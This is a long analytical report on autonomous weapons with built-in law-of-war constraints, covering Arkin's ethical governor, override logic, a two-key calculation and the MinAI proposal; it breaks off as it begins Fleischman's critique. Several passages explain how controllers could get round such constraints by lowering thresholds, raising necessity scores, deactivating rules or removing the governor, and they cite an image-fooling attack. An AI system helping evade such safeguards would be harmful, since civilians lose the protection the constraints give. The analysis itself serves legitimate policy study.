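# Autonomous weapons with built-in moral constraints, and whether the people who control them share those constraints

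## What the question asks, and who controls an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some engineers propose writing the law of war (the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law) into the weapon's software, so that it will not carry out certain attacks whatever its mission. Such a rule is a built-in constraint. People would still choose the rules, configure the weapon, switch it on and perhaps override it, and they may not share the values encoded in the software.

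An event from Afghanistan shows how the two could conflict. In July 2006 an unmanned US Predator aircraft spotted a large group of Taliban fighters, 190 by NBC News's count. Army officers wanted to attack with the Predator's missiles, according to the NBC account relayed in CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*. The military held back after realizing that the men were standing in a cemetery, probably at a funeral for fighters killed earlier that day. One unnamed officer described excitement at the find and then frustration.

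Suppose the aircraft had been autonomous, with a ban on attacks near cemeteries in its software. It finds the fighters, checks the rule and does not fire. Its commander, who expects to meet the same men in battle next week, wants the strike. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) used this cemetery as a test scene for their own software in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. Whether the commander gets his way depends not just on the code but on whether the weapon has an override (a human command that reverses the weapon's own decision to fire or not to fire), who may use it, and whether he can ask for a less restricted weapon next time.

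### Three kinds of system

*Robo-Wars*, by Leveringhaus and Giacca, divides an attack into five steps: observe, analyse, decide, act and assess. Military systems differ in who performs these steps. With a remotely piloted weapon such as the Predator, a person performs the central steps over a radio link, sometimes from thousands of miles away. A targeting support system is software that proposes targets to people, who decide whether to attack. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite and drone imagery with other data and marks possible targets for analysts.

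The Phalanx gun on warships is a simple autonomous weapon. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it tracks incoming missiles by radar and shoots at them. The same hardware can be autonomous or human-controlled, depending on how it is used. When Leveringhaus and Giacca wrote in 2014, human operators controlled the SGR-A1, an armed sentry robot in the Korean demilitarized zone, though it could in principle pick out and target people without an operator.

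Two kinds of human involvement do not take a weapon out of the autonomous class. Supervision is one. The US definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so long as they need no further input after activation. (The 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed. Little turns on it, since the same directive defines an operator as a person, a point that Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, makes.)

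People also control an autonomous weapon by setting its parameters. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. According to a UN transcript of their September 2026 session, the chair's reading is that a system still counts as an autonomous weapon if people name a class of targets and the system determines which objects within that class to attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) explains why it is sensible to draw the line there. The surroundings trigger the weapon, so the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target, or the time or place of the attack.

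Not everyone defines "autonomous weapon" that way. France has reserved the term for systems that can change their own rules of operation, and under that definition a weapon with fixed moral constraints would not be autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written in 2026 while an update of the US directive was pending, says the term still has no settled meaning.

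### The rules a constraint would have to encode

Three rules of the law of war largely govern any decision to attack. Their fullest treaty statement is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977).

Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, not civilians or civilian objects. Part of this looks easy to code, since a weapon can be given the coordinates of a hospital. Status that changes from minute to minute is harder. A soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and the weapon has to recognize this from camera images.

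Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and there is no agreed number for "excessive", so a programmer who wants a machine to apply the rule has to supply both.

Precautions in attack are duties of care before and during the strike. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the weapon and the moment that spare civilians most, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Feasibility depends on what else the attacker could have done, so applying this rule requires some knowledge of the alternatives as well as the scene.

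Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how force may be used in a given operation. They can be stricter than the law but never looser. They change from mission to mission, and armies often keep them secret. When asked about the cemetery, the US military gave no reason for holding fire. Energy Daily (2006) reported that the military's statement included the sentence "Coalition forces do not discuss rules of engagement."

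In the design by Arkin and his co-authors, the law of war supplies absolute prohibitions. The rules of engagement can add prohibitions, and they also supply the obligations, meaning the situations in which the mission requires force. The weapon fires only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does.

The source of a constraint affects who can lift it, and accounts of the cemetery case disagree about the source. NBC's officers attributed the restraint to rules of engagement. Arkin and colleagues attributed it to the law of war, reasoning that a cemetery is cultural property. Their reading is open to doubt, since fighters do not become civilians by attending a funeral, and on a common view of the law the Americans could have struck, subject to proportionality for any civilian mourners. Nobody in a commander's chain of command could lift a legal ban, but if the ban was only an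 order, the headquarters that issued it could lift it the same afternoon, and the commander would do nothing wrong by asking.

### Where people decide what the weapon does

At least six decisions shape what an autonomous weapon will and will not attack, and different people take them.

1. Writing the rules. States make the law of war by treaty and by custom. Commanders and military lawyers draft the rules of engagement, under political leaders who decide how much risk to civilians, and to their own troops, they will accept. Good drafting is not enough even for human readers: Martins (1994), writing in the *Military Law Review*, argued that the US method of imparting these rules to individual soldiers relied too heavily on a "legislative" model.

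2. Translating them into code. Engineers, often at a contractor, turn sentences into conditions that a processor can test. Arkin and colleagues treat this as a responsibility separate from authorship, and want the developer to answer for each constraint before the weapon goes into the field. They are right to separate the two. An engineer who settles how many metres "near a cemetery" means is in effect writing a rule of engagement, whatever his job title.

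3. Configuring a mission. The commander and the planning staff set the area, the duration and the classes of target. Boulanin and colleagues count such limits as one of three kinds of human control. The others are control of the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out, and supervision while the weapon operates. Configuration can also defeat a constraint without anyone touching it: if the map loaded for the mission omits the graveyard, the ban on firing near graveyards never comes into play.

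4. Activating. The operator (the person who activates, supervises or can stop the weapon) switches it on, and a commander authorises the use. A lawyer may sit beside them. Liddick (2021), in *No Legal Objection, Per Se*, recalls serving as legal adviser to a US special operations task force, with the commander turning to him to ask whether he saw any issues. In the Georgia Tech prototype that Arkin's group built, the operator logs in with a name, a military number and the date of his last training, picks a mission that a commander has already approved, accepts the obligations one at a time, accepts any prohibition that has changed since his training, and types his name to take responsibility.

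5. Overriding. The operator, his superior or both can reverse the weapon's decision, if the designers have given them the means.

6. Buying or replacing the system. Defence ministries choose which weapons to acquire and which software version to field, and legislatures pay. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the directive that has governed American practice since 2012 and that the department reissued in 2023, covers design, acquisition and testing as well as use. It provides for reviews of new autonomous weapons and for waivers of them. Human Rights Watch wants the department to make the reviews transparent and to limit the waivers.

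In this report, "controllers" means all of these people, including ministers who may never see a target and operators who have not seen the weapon's code.

Overriding deserves a closer look, because there the clash between constraint and controller comes into the open. Arkin's design has a component called the ethical governor, which checks each lethal action against the coded rules before the weapon carries it out and sets a variable, permission to fire, to true or false. The operator's override then flips the result:

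final permission = governor's permission XOR override

XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An override lets the weapon fire if the governor has withheld permission and stops it if the governor has granted permission.

The same override logic can stop the weapon or make it fire, but the safeguards differ. One person can stop it immediately from the console, while making it fire against its rules takes two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The system first shows the operator each rule he is about to break, with an explanation, and he has to tick them off. It then sends a record to legal counsel in the US military and to international authorities. Even with these safeguards, Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overrides that force the weapon to fire. They suggest that it may be wise to leave the option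 out, so that the machine can err only on the side of not firing. They also point out that such an override turns the weapon from an autonomous robot into an extension of the soldier who gave the command, and he takes on all the responsibility.

### What it means to share a constraint

The question of whether controllers share a weapon's constraints is ambiguous. If a weapon is built not to attack funerals, its commander may believe that such attacks are wrong, may think the rule foolish but follow it for fear of a court martial, or may be unable to break it because the console has no override. An observer could not ordinarily tell these cases apart, since the weapon holds fire in all of them.

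People may keep to a constraint because they fear punishment, because they are unable to break it, or because they believe in it, and these reasons hold up differently under pressure. Fear of punishment stops working when the superior who would do the punishing also wants the strike. Inability binds only the people the designers applied it to. An operator without an override cannot break the rule, but a planner can still redraw the map, and the ministry can order a new software version. Belief has the great advantage of applying to everything a person does, including designing and buying weapons, but it is the hardest of the three to verify, and anger or grief can weaken it. Neither of Arkin's safeguards relies on belief. The automatic report to legal counsel works through fear of consequences, as the paper more or less admits, and leaving out the override works through inability.

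Outward obedience reveals little about whether someone accepts a rule. The officers in 2006 were frustrated but held fire, which is equally consistent with following the rule only because they had to and with accepting it but regretting its consequences that day.

A commander may disagree with a weapon's constraints because he rejects the rule of proportionality, thinking that civilian deaths on the other side do not count, or should carry no weight against victory. Or he may accept the rule but interpret it differently from the programmer. Suppose the software forbids any strike on a mortar crew that it predicts will kill more than one civilian. The commander, whose own troops are under fire from that mortar, judges in good faith that two deaths would not be excessive, so he overrides the software. He accepts the law of war but disputes the programmer's estimate of what it allows, and he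 may be the better judge. A safeguard against commanders who reject the rule will also block those who interpret it differently, and the log entries will look much the same.

People can also accept a rule and still apply it badly. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) examines a 2010 air strike on vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan that killed as many as 23 civilians. The attackers believed the vehicles were carrying insurgents towards a US special forces team. Such a mistake can happen even when everyone involved accepts that civilians should be protected. Drawing on two internal military investigations, Holder argues that talk of legal "compliance" no longer reflects how forces reach such decisions in practice.

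A controller may also accept the rule, interpret it as everyone else does, and still conclude that he must break it this time. The political theorist Michael Walzer, on whom Arkin and colleagues rely, would allow this only in the face of imminent catastrophe, and holds that the person who breaks the rule must bear the guilt. Arkin's group would allow only a human, not the machine, to make that choice.

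### Four positions on the last word

When the constraint and the controllers disagree, something has to prevail. Four positions compete.

- Arkin would give the last word to constraints in the machine, which checks every attack against the coded law of war and holds fire if the attack fails. People could stop it at any time but could make it fire against its rules only with two keys, if at all.

- Others want no such weapon. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition would add any that humans cannot meaningfully control, though the CCW talks, as Anews reported in November 2026, produced only a mandate to continue for two more years.

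- US policy relies on the military chain of command. The US Department of Defense (the Department of War since September 2025) requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and requires designs that leave them "appropriate levels of human judgment", which, as Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses, does not mean a human in the loop.

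- The remaining position is that a machine should be able to refuse its controllers when they give a manifestly unlawful order, one so plainly criminal that a soldier would have to refuse it too. In its strict form nobody could override the refusal, whatever their rank.

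## The case for building the law of war into the weapon

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Georgia Tech roboticist Arkin is convinced that robots could break the law of war less often than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly in battle. He thinks this is reason enough to pursue ethical autonomy, since fewer civilians would die.

His best argument concerns self-defence. A soldier who cannot tell whether the man in the doorway is holding a rifle may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot isn't alive, so its commander can send it closer for another look and accept that it may be destroyed. Arkin and colleagues add that soldiers commonly plead self-defence after killing civilians, and that nobody could make that plea for a robot. They concede that a robot might still shoot to protect human soldiers under attack, which leaves much of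 the problem in place wherever robots and soldiers fight together. There is also no guarantee that a military will build its robots to put civilians ahead of the robots' own survival, especially if each one is expensive.

A robot also feels no rage or fear. Arkin cites a survey of US troops in Iraq that linked anger to the mistreatment of civilians. He also describes "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988, and that software need not have the same weakness. But emotion also restrains killing. The same paper cites US Army interviews with 400 men from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have long disputed the figure. Arkin takes the low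 rate as a sign of how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but it could equally be called a reluctance to kill, which a robot would not have.

His other arguments, which I find weaker, are that future sensors will detect more than a soldier can, that a computer can combine more information before it fires, and that a robot in a mixed team could monitor the humans and report their violations, which might itself restrain them.

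The claim that autonomous weapons will have better sensors and faster processing is a prediction about engineering, and a human with the same equipment would benefit too. A report of a violation helps only if the officer who receives it wants to know about the violation.

Arkin documents the failings of soldiers at length, but he had no evidence at the time of writing that robots would do better. He says it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed. In a chapter of UNODA (2017), a collection from the UN's disarmament office, he repeats the same reasons almost word for word and judges that the technology is "likely a decade or two away" from the battlefield.

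### The ethical governor step by step

The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. The governor can allow a proposed attack, change the weapon or the aim, or suppress the attack, but it never proposes one itself. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

Its rules are short records in a database. The rule that stops the cemetery strike looks like this:

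| Field | What it holds | In the cemetery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule counts on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A label for people to read | Ban on attacks close to cultural property |
| Full description | The rule in words | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
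| Logical form | The condition that the processor tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Another field, the classification, sorts rules by kind (proportionality, for example) so that the software can check them in order. The descriptions let a person read why the weapon held fire, but the software doesn't use them in its check.

The last two rows of the table show that a rule protecting cultural property from attack became, in code, a much stricter rule protecting anyone standing close to it. Somebody at Georgia Tech made that change while turning a sentence into a condition. This change favours restraint, but a translator could just as easily make a rule more permissive by mistake.

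The software keeps its rules in two places. Long-term memory holds the law of war and the standing rules of engagement, and changing an entry that encodes the law takes permission from two people. Short-term memory holds the rules for the current mission. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. The sensors report each object as a pair: a class, such as combatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, someone has set a threshold, τ, for each class. If λ is below τ the weapon may not fire, though it can manoeuvre for a better view.

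2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a cultural landmark". It rebuilds the whole set each time the control software proposes an action.

3. It tests every active prohibition. A single true one blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the weapon alerts friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the block and replans.

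4. It tests the obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one must be true, or the weapon carries on with its mission without firing.

5. It looks for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians within a set limit. If it finds none, the weapon does not fire.

Only then does the variable called permission-to-fire become true. As a formula:

permission to fire = (λ ≥ τ) AND (no prohibition is true) AND (at least one obligation is true) AND (an acceptable weapon and release point exist)

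Requiring an obligation to attack is unusual, because the law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but does not generally require it. Arkin and colleagues accept that a design could rely on permission alone. They reject that option on grounds of responsibility, because a weapon that needed only permission could attack any lawful target it came across without anyone having asked for that particular attack. Arkin writes in the UNODA chapter that an obligation derives from a human commander and must be present before the weapon may attack. The obligation also removes the discretion a soldier has to let a fleeing enemy go when he could lawfully shoot him. Once the conditions hold, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it.

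The weakest step is the first, classifying the situation. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that somebody or something must do this correctly before any coded rule can apply. A civilian who takes part in the fighting becomes a lawful target, and a machine that mistakes civilians for fighters, or fighters for civilians, will apply the wrong rule. Arkin's group itself describes accurate target recognition in the fog of war as a major assumption of its research, and Arkin lists it among the "daunting problems" that remain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, says the main unsolved difficulty is converting constraints into signals a weapon can act on.

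### Signing for the mission, and overriding it

A second component, the responsibility advisor, addresses an objection from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. He argued that someone must be answerable for a war crime, and that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what an autonomous weapon did. Arkin and colleagues reply that this problem can be solved if people explicitly accept responsibility in advance, at each stage of deployment. This is why the operator reviews the obligations one by one and types his name.

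Besides a signature, this review requires an explanation of each obligation that shows why the attack is militarily necessary, how the weapon decides who is a combatant, and how it will keep its response proportionate. The prototype follows each obligation with case studies from the news, each with a summary, the applicable law and a relevance rating. The full design would also show the operator how ethicists had judged similar missions and require him to confirm that he had read their opinions.

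In the prototype, the operator confirms by clicking a box. People often accept software licences the same way, without reading the terms. The click and the typed name establish who is responsible for the mission, but they don't show that the operator understood the rules, let alone agrees with them.

The reply to Sparrow's worry about fairness is better. It is unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee, so the design keeps the rules in a form that people can inspect and allows no learning during a mission. An operator can therefore know in advance which rules the weapon will apply, though not, in the same way, how it will interpret the camera images of a given scene. Arkin and colleagues kept opaque kinds of machine learning out of the ethical components, but the best image recognition relies on them, and the weapon needs image recognition to establish the facts to which it applies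 the rules.

Once the weapon is in the field, the operator's remaining power is the override. The four possible cases are:

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (do not fire) | False (none) | False | The weapon holds fire |
| False (do not fire) | True | True | The operator makes the weapon fire against its rules |
| True (may fire) | False (none) | True | The weapon fires, as an obligation requires |
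| True (may fire) | True | False | The operator stops the attack |

Arkin and colleagues adapted the two-key rule for forcing an attack from an existing safety precept for unmanned systems. The two people must send their messages in the right order, and neither message may come from the platform that launches the weapon. The value of the second key depends on whether the two people would ever disagree. The operator can lift some prohibitions and leave others in force. The system automatically notifies legal counsel after the override takes effect, so the lawyers can review the decision but cannot veto it. The notice is useful because it makes the operator think about the lawyers before overriding.

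Taken literally, the XOR rule is flawed because an override reverses the governor's output even if that output later changes. Suppose an operator overrides the governor to stop an attack it has allowed, and a moment later a child walks into view and the governor's output changes to forbid firing. If the override is still in place, it reverses the new output too, and the weapon is permitted to fire. A real weapon would need separate commands, one that can only stop an attack and one that can only permit it.

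Leaving out the power to force an attack removes this danger along with the more obvious one. The formula then shrinks to a plain veto:

final permission = governor's permission AND no override

Arkin and colleagues come close to recommending this. They keep the other option open only for Walzer's case of imminent catastrophe.

### What the 2009 test measured

Arkin and colleagues tested whether the responsibility advisor showed users all of a mission's obligations and prohibitions. An experimenter played a naive user trying to carry out two missions. In the cemetery scenario, the software correctly showed that he was obliged to fire on the targets but prohibited from firing on any that were near cultural property.

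The other scenario came from a video called "Apache Rules the Night", in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a roadside bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then instructed to kill the wounded man before destroying the remaining truck. For an unmanned aircraft on a similar mission, the advisor displayed the rules on prisoners of war, which the Apache pilot had presumably heard of too. The software passed this check because the right rules appeared on the screen. But the user was a member of the research team who faced no pressure to fire, and nobody measured whether seeing the rules changed what he did.

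The group also tested the governor in simulation, using a drone programmed to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have strikes to block. In the cemetery scenario, the governor blocked the strike. This confirms that the logic works when the inputs are right, as they were in the simulation, where the drone recognised the fighters with confidence and had the cemetery's location.

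The 2009 paper announced experiments to test whether users with the advisor follow the law and the rules of engagement better than users without it. This is the comparison that matters here, but no results appear to have been published. Arkin's 2017 survey of the field mentions none, although it reviews the governor and several similar systems. By then the governor also had a use in health care, where a small humanoid robot steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a carer go wrong. The closest military example came from the US Naval Postgraduate School, where researchers tested constraints that keep an undersea vehicle out of forbidden areas while it completes a search.

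The US government has since begun looking for a way to measure such behaviour. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, which lasts 24 months according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. The contractors build virtual scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty and aim to score how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle each. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," said T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme. ASIMOV is meant to test machines, not the people who operate them. It also treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of its work, so a weapon could presumably lose marks for departing from that intent. It is not clear from the announcement how the benchmark would score a weapon whose commander wants something unlawful.

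### A weapon that only refuses

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin tries to code too much. They propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, and call Arkin's governor "maximally just". People choose the target through the usual military process and send it to the weapon. The weapon's only moral task is to break off the attack if it unexpectedly detects something protected near the target, such as a Red Cross emblem, a hospital or religious site on its map, or a sign of surrender. The designers hard-code these few constraints.

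An engineer could build this idea into an ordinary guided missile whose target a person has picked, so it does not require an autonomous weapon as this report defines one. It also addresses some of the concerns behind a ban, since a person still decides whom to attack and the machine can only reduce the killing. Galliott and Scholz nonetheless present it as an argument against banning AI in weapons, because a broad ban would also stop this use.

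Their examples show how narrow the proposal is. One is a missile strike on a Red Cross facility, which a weapon that recognises the emblem might prevent. Another is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. Passenger trains carry no protective emblem, and neither do most civilians. To save the train, the designers would have to build the weapon to recognise civilian trains, then buses, then crowds, and each addition brings back some of the interpretation that MinAI was supposed to avoid.

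A possible objection is that fighters will paint red crosses on their roofs. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is perfidy, which violates the law of war, and that checking suspicious emblems against Red Cross records would expose it. More importantly, they say, the weapon reacts only to unexpected protected objects. If the targeting staff already know about the emblem and judge it false, they can tell the weapon so, and a log records the decision.

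That is a sensible response to perfidy, but a commander who knows that the hospital is real can declare it in the same way. MinAI therefore protects hospitals much better against mistakes than against deliberate attacks.

The weapon must also recognise the emblem. In one experiment, researchers doctored road signs to look worn, and image software read every stop sign as a speed limit. Galliott and Scholz cite a rebuttal in which a different kind of software, which first finds the sign in the scene and then identifies it, got every sign right. The rebuttal dates from 2017 and addresses only one attack, and Galliott and Scholz call for more research. They want to publish the code and the training images so that outsiders can keep testing them and poorer states can use them cheaply.

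### Can a programmer code proportionality?

Critics of Arkin's design usually attack its handling of proportionality, since a program seems to have nothing to calculate with without a common unit. Scholz and Galliott call reasoning about proportionality and rules of engagement "a hard problem" in *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of their proposal, and MinAI leaves that reasoning to people.

Arkin's group did code it, after a fashion. Each target carries a military necessity score from 1 to 5, and the prototype looks up how much collateral damage that score will bear:

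| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The group says that these values are purely hypothetical. The software applies them by first selecting the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It then searches for the release point that would do the least harm, excluding any that would break a prohibition. If the harm still exceeds what the score allows, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon qualifies, it cancels the attack.

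In the simulation, an enemy convoy stops between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The convoy has a score of 2. The drone carries Hellfire missiles, assumed to be 20% effective against such a convoy, and 500-pound bombs, assumed to be 90% effective. The software picks a bomb and finds a release point that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi. That counts as low damage, so the governor permits the strike.

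Proportionality requires judging whether the harm to the taxi's passengers would be excessive relative to the military value of attacking the convoy. People made that judgment in advance, when they scored the convoy and filled in the table, and the software looked up the result. (Arkin's group describes the score of 2 as "relatively low" in one passage and as moderate in another.) People also chose the order of the search. The software tries the most effective weapon first and uses it if the harm is tolerable, even where a smaller weapon would hurt fewer people. That order can be defended, since a missile that usually fails may make a second strike necessary, but it does not obviously satisfy the duty to spare civilians.

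The objection is right that a program like this does not weigh lives against advantage, but coding may still have value. A headquarters could give human pilots the same table, and a limit written down calmly in advance may well hold better than an angry person's judgement. The drawback is rigidity. A bridge that matters enormously on Monday may be worthless by Thursday, and a score assigned before the mission will not reflect the change unless somebody updates it.

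In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt call the related fear that AI will never be reliable enough to use force proportionately reasonable, but say it would justify a complete ban only if military developers could not anticipate the machine's errors. Their argument addresses error rates but doesn't resolve the taxi example, where people can still disagree about whether the convoy was worth the deaths even if the machine estimates them perfectly.

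### Where the controllers' values enter

A commander who dislikes the weapon's rules may not need the override. If he lowers the threshold τ, the weapon will fire on weaker evidence that a man is a fighter. Raising the convoy's necessity score from 2 to 5 makes high collateral damage acceptable. Setting a rule to inactive removes it from the check, and adding an obligation widens the range of things the weapon must attack. After any of these changes, the governor still works as its designers intended, and no notice goes to the lawyers because the weapon breaks no rule then in force. Arkin describes a two-key lock on the coded law of war, but none on the thresholds or necessity scores.

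Some designers want the weapon to be easy to adjust. Galliott and colleagues see it as an advantage that legitimate leaders can alter an AI weapon's settings during a mission, "even seconds before impacting the target". A leader could use that ability to call off a strike when a school bus appears, but could also use it to make the weapon ignore the bus, so the argument depends heavily on the leaders being legitimate. They do include a condition for ethical use that people must meet because recognition software cannot meet it for them, which is that the decision to deploy the weapon must itself comply with the norms of just war.

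*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems, including autonomous weapons, as legal objects tied to identified persons. Legal instruments would govern each system, and software would evaluate them as the system acts. A mission plan could be one of these instruments. The paper leaves empirical validation as an open question. Such a scheme could at least let an investigator find out who changed what, including which officer lowered the threshold, though perhaps only after the strike.

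*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) ranks strengthening the legal review of new weapons as the easiest of the available measures. Getting operators to use the weapons with a "human-centric, ethical mindset" is harder but achievable. *Demonstrating Restraint* assumes less good faith from operators and states. It says the weapon's decision logic must withstand deception by its own operator as well as by the enemy, and outsiders need some way to check that the state is not building replacement weapons without the constraints.

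## The case that a weapon is only as ethical as its controllers

Critics of built-in constraints have an argument that applies whether or not the software works. A defence minister might think that villagers who shelter insurgents deserve whatever happens to them, while his weapons carry a rule against attacking those villagers.

- If he can override or rewrite the rule, he will, and it does not stop him.
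- If he cannot, he will buy or build a weapon without it.

Either way, the rule binds only people who already accept it, and they would probably have held fire without it. On this argument, a weapon is therefore only as ethical as its controllers. Both halves of the dilemma are partly true, but the reasoning in each is too hasty.

### If the controllers can change the rule

The person who most wants to break a rule at a given moment is seldom the person who can change it. The first half overlooks this because it treats the controllers as one person with one set of powers. A sergeant whose friend died that morning may want to fire on the next person he sees carrying a shovel, but he has no access to the code, and if the designers did not include an override, he cannot make the weapon fire. The minister can have his contractors change the code, but that would take weeks, and he lacks the sergeant's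 personal motive.

So a constraint can stop people who act in haste, because removing it requires a software update, and their anger will usually fade before the update is finished. It can also stop a careless officer who would never knowingly bomb a clinic but did not check the map, and a junior officer who wants to override the constraint but lacks the passwords. This is a large part of what Arkin hoped for, since his evidence about anger and panic concerns soldiers in the field.

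Built-in moral constraints do not restrain a minister who controls their settings. A minister without autonomous weapons has to rely on subordinates, some of whom will object, stall or aim badly. Built-in constraints make an armed force follow the values of whoever controls the settings, more closely than soldiers ever followed orders. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the people at the top are more scrupulous than their subordinates.

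How much a weapon's built-in constraints can prevent depends on where atrocities start. In a blog post, *Are robot weapons less responsible than child soldiers?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson discusses Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees. She writes that the guards did wrong, but that the superiors who put them there without suitable training or supervision were at least as culpable. A constraint on the guards would have dealt with only their part of the wrongdoing.

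### If they cannot

Replacing a weapon takes money, time and engineers, and some of the engineers may refuse or talk to a newspaper. Unlike a country with its own arms industry, a small country that imports weapons with locked code may have to accept the exporter's rules for years.

Arkin's architecture makes the governor unusually easy to replace because it is a separate component. Without it, the drone in his group's simulation would still be a working weapon, and it would attack every enemy it identified. Designers could prevent clean removal by spreading the constraint through the whole system, but that would also make it hard to inspect, and Arkin's account of responsibility depends on inspection.

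Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that once one country can field weapons that need no human oversight, every other country will have a powerful incentive to do the same. Combat, especially in the air, may soon move faster than people can react, and the radio link between a weapon and its supervisor is an obvious target for jamming.

These reasons for dropping the human supervisor apply much less to coded rules, though, because a processor can check a rule very quickly and without a radio link. If Sparrow is right about the race, militaries will drop human oversight first and coded rules may be the only check left, which is a reason to include them. Coded rules do make a force give up some targets. If its weapons won't attack a cemetery, it will face the fighters there again later, and its generals will notice if the enemy's weapons have no such rule.

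Arkin's side can reply that a constrained weapon should be compared with an unconstrained one. Arkin and colleagues regard autonomous attacks as "a simple matter of time", and point out that Sparrow also expects such weapons to arrive. If they are right, a constraint that somebody might later remove is still better than none. The reply is sound as long as the promise of a constraint does not lead people to build more of these weapons.

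### What a second key is worth

The two-key override is the design's built-in protection against controllers who reject the rules. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, illustrates what it can achieve.

Suppose the governor refuses 1,000 unlawful strikes, and each time somebody asks for an override. Each of two key-holders would approve an unlawful strike with probability *d* = 0.10. With a single key, about 100 of the strikes would go ahead. With two keys, the answer depends on how alike the key-holders are. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their decisions, which is 0 if one person's decision reveals nothing about the other's and 1 if they always decide the same way. Then:

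probability that both approve = *d*² + *ρd*(1 − *d*)

The first term is the chance that two unrelated people both say yes, and the second is how much their similarity adds to that chance. With *d* = 0.10, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

| Correlation *ρ* | Chance that the second approves once the first has | Unlawful strikes that go ahead, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 55 |
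| 1 | 100% | 100 |

If the two always agree, the second key achieves nothing. It protects only to the extent that the key-holders' values are independent.

Arkin and colleagues would ideally give the keys to the operator and his immediate superior, who have a great deal in common. They belong to the same unit, have heard the same briefing and may have lost the same friends, and the superior probably writes the operator's appraisal. The correlation is also likely to rise just when the protection matters. Arkin and colleagues cite Walzer on one way the law of war erodes, in which people convinced of the urgency of their cause slowly come to discount the enemy's rights. That attitude spreads through a whole command. If it pushed *d* up to 0.30 and *ρ* to 0.8, the two keyholders would let through 258 strikes in 1,000.

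A better second key-holder would be an outsider, perhaps a lawyer who answers to a different ministry or an officer from an allied country. However, an outsider could also block justified overrides, because the software will sometimes refuse a lawful strike. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 lawful strikes and each key-holder would approve an override with probability 0.90. The same formula gives 900 approvals if the two always agree and 810 if they are independent. Independence therefore prevents 90 lawful strikes as well as 90 unlawful ones, which seems worthwhile if the two kinds of refusal are equally common. But if the sensors keep mistaking barns for hospitals, most refusals will be errors, and commanders will have a good reason to ask for a key-holder who thinks as they do.

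Leaving out the override, as Arkin's group is inclined to do, prevents all forced strikes, however correlated the two keyholders' decisions are. A controller who wants the strike would then adjust the thresholds and the map instead, which doesn't require a second person's key.

### Fleischman's smoke-screen

William Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, argues in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (2015) that research on an ethical governor is immoral because it serves as an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes the weapons look legitimate. His argument combines claims about engineering, motives and war.

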